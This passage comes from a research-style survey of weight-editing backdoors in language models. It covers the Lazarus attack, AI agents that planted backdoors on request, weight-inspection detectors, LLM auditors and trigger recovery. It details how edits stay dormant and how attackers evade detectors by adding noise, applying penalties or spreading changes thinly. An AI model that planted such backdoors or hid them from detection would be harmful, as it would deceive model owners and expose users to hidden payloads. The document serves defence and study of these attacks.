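On ordinary tasks, the edited Qwen models did about as well as the original or slightly worse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate fell from 46.6% to 42.1% for both triggers. The difference is four of 88 tasks, each attempted once, so it could be chance. On two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, average accuracy fell by 0 to 4.2 percentage points. An owner who didn't have the original model's scores would be unlikely to suspect a backdoor from these results.

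A payload that works in several kinds of agent requires editing more neurons, because agents use different command formats and the same command therefore requires different tokens. Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in Qwen to make one command work in 15 formats, then tested it in three agents.

| Agent | Format included in the fitting data | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
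| terminus-2 | Yes | 26.2% |
| swe-agent | No | 40.0% |

In terminus-2, 88 of the 96 failures had every token of the command right and only the surrounding punctuation or formatting wrong. The strict format therefore caused most of the failures, and the command itself was fairly easy to install. The figure of "fewer than ten neurons" applies to a short payload in one format.

### AI agents as editors

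In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea of Lazarus, which is that one can edit dormant neurons individually and chain them to produce a payload of several tokens. Zeng and colleagues then spent months formalising the attack, testing it on more models and developing defences. Hong and colleagues' image backdoors had already used expendable neurons that stay silent on clean inputs. Lazarus added the chaining, in which successive neurons write successive tokens.

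Liu and colleagues, who obtained the one-neuron backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B, studied whether an agent could plant a backdoor on its own from a written description. They used DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model, as the agent. It could inspect the target model's weights, measure activations, and test its edits on a few hundred labelled reviews. It could not use gradient training, and nobody told it which layer to change or how.

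They ran 18 sessions, six on each of three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The mean ASR was 99.2% on reviews from the source the agent had used and 97.6% on reviews from the other source. On average, a session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. All 18 sessions ended with a working backdoor, but this is not quite a success rate, because three of the Llama sessions were replacements that the team ran to comply with the experiment's rules.

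The agent's first edits were much less precise. They also changed the answers for similar strings such as "§ §", raising the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst case. The agent revised the edit in 17 of the 18 sessions, and the worst-case increase fell to an average of 3.7 points.

In 17 sessions, the agent put its final edit in the last block, the same region that Lazarus uses. In one Llama session, the trigger differed from similar strings by a factor of only 1.5 to 5 at the start of the network but by a factor of 60 after the last block, which helps explain this choice. The only session that ended with an edit in a middle block changed the weights more than any other session on that model and caused the largest drop in mathematics scores.

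### Seventeen of eighteen edits were not single-neuron edits

Apart from the one-neuron session, the agent changed between 3.7 and 26.6 million weights each time. It did so by adding a multiple of an outer product to a weight matrix:

W′ = W + α u vᵀ

This changes the weight in row i and column j by α × uᵢ × vⱼ, so nearly every weight in the matrix changes a little. But the effect on the layer's output is simple. With z for the list of the neurons' activations,

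change in output = α (v · z) u

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations z = (2, 1, 0) on ordinary text and z = (2, 1, 3) on the trigger. If v is (1, −2, 1), the dot product v · z is 0 on ordinary text and 3 on the trigger, so the layer adds a multiple of u only when the trigger is present. In 16 of the 17 sessions, the agent based u on the difference between the stored vectors for "Negative" and "Positive".

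A dense edit like this acts much like one extra neuron that takes input from all the others. It fires under one condition and writes in one direction, so the number of changed weights doesn't reliably indicate how complicated a backdoor is. However, no single existing neuron implements the backdoor, so ablating neurons one at a time might not reveal it.

The six Llama sessions can be compared with each other because they use the same model. "Worst error" is the largest increase, in percentage points, in the error rate on strings similar to the trigger.

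| Session | Weights changed | ASR, same source | Worst error, same source | ASR, other source | Worst error, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb 1 | 16.8 million | 99.0% | 4.4 | 96.3% | 1.4 |
| IMDb 2 | 16.7 million | 92.1% | 4.9 | 86.9% | 0.7 |
| IMDb 3 (one neuron) | 6,144 | 99.8% | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| Yelp 1 | 16.7 million | 100% | 1.3 | 100% | 12.3 |
| Yelp 2 | 16.7 million | 100% | 0.6 | 100% | 2.2 |
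| Yelp 3 | 16.7 million | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 17.1 |

The one-neuron edit was by far the most selective, probably because of its gate. A dense edit responds in proportion to v · z, so a string that partly resembles the trigger produces part of the effect, whereas a gate can suppress a partial match almost completely. But this result comes from a single session, so it does not establish that one-neuron edits are generally better or that an agent would find one again. Liu and colleagues list reproducibility as a question for future work.

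The task was also easier than the one in Lazarus. The model only had to prefer one of two single-token labels, so one neuron was enough. Neither study shows whether its backdoor survives fine-tuning, as BadEdit's backdoor did. Fine-tuning might hardly change a silent neuron's weights, but it could change the inputs the neuron receives from earlier layers.

### Editing a model without running it

Wang, Lu and Li imposed stricter rules in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026). Their editors received the weights and a written description of the backdoor, but no examples of the task. The editors could not run the target model, compute gradients or see test results before submitting the edited weights.

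The team compared five editors on three targets: a small network for handwritten digits, the photograph classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model they had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The triggers were a white patch in the corner of an image and the word "flag" at the end of an article. Before editing, clean accuracy was 92.0% on photographs and 94.8% on news.

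| Editor | Digits: ASR | Digits: weights changed | Photographs: ASR | Photographs: clean accuracy | News: ASR | News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 6 | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 913 | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 1,052 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 8,475 | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
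| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1,179 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. In the digit network, it changed six weights, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In Qwen, it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the model. Wang and colleagues count weights rather than neurons, so their results do not show how many neurons carry the backdoor. One feed-forward neuron in Qwen has 3 × 896 = 2,688 weights, so Astra changed about as many weights as 44 complete neurons contain.

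Changing fewer weights did not reliably reduce the side effects. Among the four successful edits to ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights, 29,769, but lowered clean accuracy by more than 22 percentage points. Astra's edit changed 83,407 weights and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

Each cell in the table describes one edited model. Wang and colleagues do not have complete records of all the attempts, so the table does not show how often an editor would succeed or refuse. The trigger for Qwen always appeared at the end of the article, just before the model chose a category. In its notes while editing, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested using this fixed position to recognise the trigger. It is unclear how selective Astra's backdoor is without tests of "flag" elsewhere in an article.

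DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed on Qwen here, but a version of the same model succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' sessions. Although the targets and triggers differed, it most likely did better there because it could measure activations and test its edits before submitting them. Astra succeeded without being able to do either.

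## Finding edited neurons by inspecting the weights (2026)

Ordinary testing will usually miss an edited neuron that stays inactive until its trigger appears. But a checkpoint's weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the prompt, so a defender who knows what edited neurons tend to look like can search the weights for them without knowing the trigger.

Size is the most obvious clue. To force a token, a neuron has to add a vector to the residual stream that outweighs everything else the model has computed. The neuron's own weights limit how long that vector can be:

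length of the added vector ≤ ‖gateₙ‖ × ‖upₙ‖ × ‖downₙ‖ × ‖h‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and h is the layer's input. The limit holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, and silu never increases a number's magnitude. If h has length 10 and the neuron must add a vector of length 300, the lengths of its three weight vectors must multiply to at least 3. An attacker can shorten the down vector only by lengthening the gate or up vector.

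Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for Lazarus payloads of several tokens, assuming one neuron per token and sufficiently strong and independent outputs. An edited neuron may still not look unusual, because ordinary neurons can have large weights too. The guaranteed minimum for the largest product also falls when the same total output is spread over more neurons. With 70 neurons, it is a tenth of what it is with seven.

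### Five measurements of the last layer

Zeng and colleagues built a detector that uses five measurements of the suspect model's last feed-forward layer. It does not require running the model or having a clean copy of it.

Two of the measurements score every neuron in the layer and keep the highest score. A language model with information about the attack's code suggested them. The first combines the three lengths:

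size score(n) = |z(log ‖gateₙ‖ + log ‖upₙ‖ + log ‖downₙ‖)|

Here z is how far the sum is from the layer's median, relative to the spread among the layer's neurons. A neuron scores high if its sum is unusually small or unusually large.

The second measurement, rank agreement, ranks the layer's N neurons three times, by the length of each weight vector. With r for a neuron's distance from the nearer end of a ranking (1 for first or last place), it adds up

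log N − log r

over the three rankings. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, one that comes first in all three scores 27.6, and one in the middle of all three scores 2.1. A neuron that comes first in only one ranking and in the middle of the others scores 10.6.

The other three measurements follow from how Lazarus builds its neurons, and they examine only the neuron with the longest down vector:

- **Gate and up alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the gate and up vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, as in the basic Lazarus construction, and 0 if they are perpendicular.
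- **Token alignment** is the largest cosine between the down vector and any token's stored output vector, after a correction for the final rescaling and for what all tokens have in common. A neuron that promotes one payload token should score high.
- **Write magnitude** is how unusual the down vector's length is for the layer.

If an ordinary neuron happens to have the longest down vector, these three measurements describe the wrong neuron.

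### How well the detector worked

Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted a logistic regression, which combines the measurements into a probability that a checkpoint was edited, on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. They flagged a checkpoint if this probability exceeded 50%.

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 |
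|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | 25 | 5 |
| These three together | 28 | 3 |
| Size score | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 |
| Size score and rank agreement | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 32 | 3 |

All five scores together detected 91.4% of the edited checkpoints, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. The size score alone flagged nearly half of the clean models, so weight size by itself is a poor sign of tampering.

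With 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be from 2% to 26% (at 95% confidence). The detection rate is harder to interpret because many of the edited checkpoints are nearly the same. They come from three base models with two triggers each, and every combination has one unrefined edit and 18 refined ones. The refined versions overwrite the same neurons and differ only in their refinement settings. The team split the checkpoints at random within each class, so the training data almost certainly included other versions of the edits in the test. The 91.4% therefore measures how well the detector recognises new variants of edits in its training data, and the detector may do worse on a fourth base model.

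### Audits by language models

Zeng and colleagues also gave all 217 checkpoints to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one checkpoint per session. In each session, the auditing model had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the checkpoint, with no clean copy and no hint about the attack. It then had to label the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
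|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors raised far fewer false alarms than the detector but missed more edits. Astra never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but also 47 of the edited ones. Frontier agents can detect these edits only some of the time, though Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as one they can detect.

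In an exploratory trial, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, audited an edited and an unedited Nemotron. In the edited model, it found all seven changed neurons and recovered the payload, although an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In the unedited model, it mistook an activation linked to an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks arise in ordinary training, so natural outliers can look like planted ones.

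### When backdoors are rare

With a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, most of the detector's flags would be wrong if edited checkpoints are rare. Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of which contain a Lazarus edit. The detector would catch about 0.914 × 10 ≈ 9 of them. It would also flag about 0.097 × 9,990 ≈ 969 clean checkpoints, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

| Method | Edited checkpoints caught, of 10 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are right |
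|---|---|---|---|
| Five-measurement detector | 9.1 | 967 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 | 97 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | 194 | 2.8% |

Astra's row rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints, and its true rate could be as high as about 5%.

The detector is still useful for narrowing the search. Among the checkpoints it doesn't flag, only about 1 in 10,500 would be edited, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. The hub could then have Astra audit the 976 flagged checkpoints. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, about 7 edited and 9 clean checkpoints would remain, few enough for people to examine. But both methods may flag the same natural outliers, which would leave more false alarms.

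### Comparing a model with its base

If a checkpoint is supposed to be identical to the official release, comparing the two files exposes any edit. But many checkpoints on public hubs are fine-tuned or quantized, so they legitimately differ from the original almost everywhere. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with its declared base and looking for large changes concentrated in a few weight vectors, the pattern an edit produces.

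Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how far each row of a changed weight matrix had moved. In Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, a backdoor changed about 0.0002% of the weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models had the same most probable next token at every position tested. Yet the change in the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

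A large change doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In two other models, rows stood out by 105 and 92 standard deviations although the attempted backdoor did not produce its payload, and harmless fine-tuning also left anomalies. Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a base model by inserting rare tokens and examining the responses. Among 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious. No model passed, so a user could not identify safe models with the scanner. Tanveer had also refined its rules on some of the same models.

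In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried to describe what a change to a model's weights does, so that a reviewer could compare that description with what the supplier was supposed to change. The main backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small model that writes code, send web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". These backdoors came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so the method addresses a different attack from Lazarus.

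A script feeds the vector for a token such as "test" into the last feed-forward layer of both models. It subtracts one output from the other and lists the tokens whose scores the difference raises most. In one backdoored model, "invalid" topped the list for "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. A language model then reads a one-page summary of these results and a short statement of the intended changes.

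The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the summary lines that revealed the backdoor, and only one when the statement said that the new address was intended. A simple script reading the same page also flagged 40 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 clean ones.

Inspecting the weights had no clear advantage over running the models. The same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 when it read a comparison of the two models' predictions on six example tasks. It also found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

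The weight summary failed completely on 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained in place of the full model. These adapters changed only attention, so the table for the last feed-forward layer was empty. Other measurements can work on adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 numbers computed from each adapter's attention weights. It separated poisoned from benign adapters with 100% accuracy for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

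Such a classifier must be trained on poisoned examples, and according to Khilar, that study used 100 poisoned and 400 benign adapters per model. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that ranked every backdoored adapter above every clean one at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

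A defender who knew the trigger could confirm a backdoor directly, but the gradient searches in ToxScreen recovered no triggers. Khilar instead looked for the trigger in the weight changes of backdoored fine-tuned models, without running the suspect model.

The idea is that a model trained to watch for one token must change how its early layers react to that token. The method has four steps:

1. **Subtract.** The defender subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to get the change ΔW in each matrix.
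2. **Probe.** For every token in the vocabulary, the defender uses the base model to find the vector x that the token typically has when it enters a layer. The length ‖ΔW x‖ shows how strongly the change acts on that token.
3. **Standardise.** The defender makes the same measurement on differences between clean fine-tunes of the base model, and converts the suspect's value into a number of standard deviations above their average.
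4. **Rank.** The defender takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

The standardised score of token k is

z(k) = (‖ΔW x‖ − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

where the first term is itself an average over the matrices that read the layer's input. Suppose a common token has a raw value of 5, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its score is 2. A rare token with a raw value of 3, a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 10, so it ranks higher despite its smaller raw value.

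This correction is essential because all fine-tunes of a model tend to change it in similar directions. The raw values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar scored three backdoors both ways and recovered the trigger in all three with the correction and in none without it.

Khilar finalized the procedure before applying it to new triggers in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. In a separate test on six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

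These results depend on favourable conditions. The defender had the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it. The experiments covered only one task and models of at most 0.5 billion parameters, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. However, the attacker left the token embeddings unchanged, which makes recovery harder because it removes the most obvious place to look.

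The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value still left the attack success rate at 97%. Khilar also did not test edits like Lazarus, which don't change the early layers that the method normally scans.

### Attackers who adapt

Khilar also played the attacker, trying increasingly deliberate ways to hide the trigger from the method.

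| Attacker's strategy | Backdoors with a trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| No evasion | 14 of 14 |
| Leave the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Do that, then retrain those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leave the first 13 layers unchanged during poisoning, then add noise or a clean fine-tune's changes to them | 0 of 16 |
| Penalise the trigger's score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths |

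Adding noise to the 13 layers left the attack success rate at 100%. So did the penalty, which also left clean accuracy at 88%. An attacker who knows how the method works can therefore hide the backdoor from it with no measured drop in the attack success rate. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of the eight penalised models, so checking a longer list of candidates might have caught it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

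Nobody has reported a comparable test of the Lazarus detector. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on the kind of edit it was built to find, and they list tests on other kinds as future work. This is its main weakness, since an attack can work without at least some of the traces it looks for. In one experiment, the team skipped the basic construction and refined the dormant neurons from their original weights, and the attack still succeeded on 78% to 98% of triggered contexts in new tasks. They did not run the detector on these versions, in which the gate and up alignment may be weaker.

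An attacker could also penalise unusual weights during refinement or divide the payload among more neurons. It is unknown how much either change would weaken the attack. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't apply here because they cover a different kind of network.

An attacker can also evade the detector by changing many neurons slightly. Liu and colleagues, whose AI agent usually did this, warn that a backdoor can escape standard checks when it shifts the size of the weights by less than 1%. All five Lazarus measurements are designed to find a single neuron that stands out, so they would probably miss such an edit. Comparing the model with a trusted base would still show that the last layer had changed.

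### Signed histories and limited permissions

That comparison requires knowing which base model to use. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers publish a signed manifest, a record of where a model came from and how each version differs from the one before. The signature can reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor that an employee with write access inserted before the developer signed the model. The file also needs checking again after delivery, because someone could alter it on the user's system.

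No check of the weights is certain to find a backdoor, so users also need to limit the permissions a payload would have. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them. They also advise logging its commands and network connections, and requiring approval before it changes files or sends data elsewhere. As Tanveer points out, a model that writes a harmful command has not yet carried it out, so the surrounding software can still block it even if nobody has discovered the backdoor.
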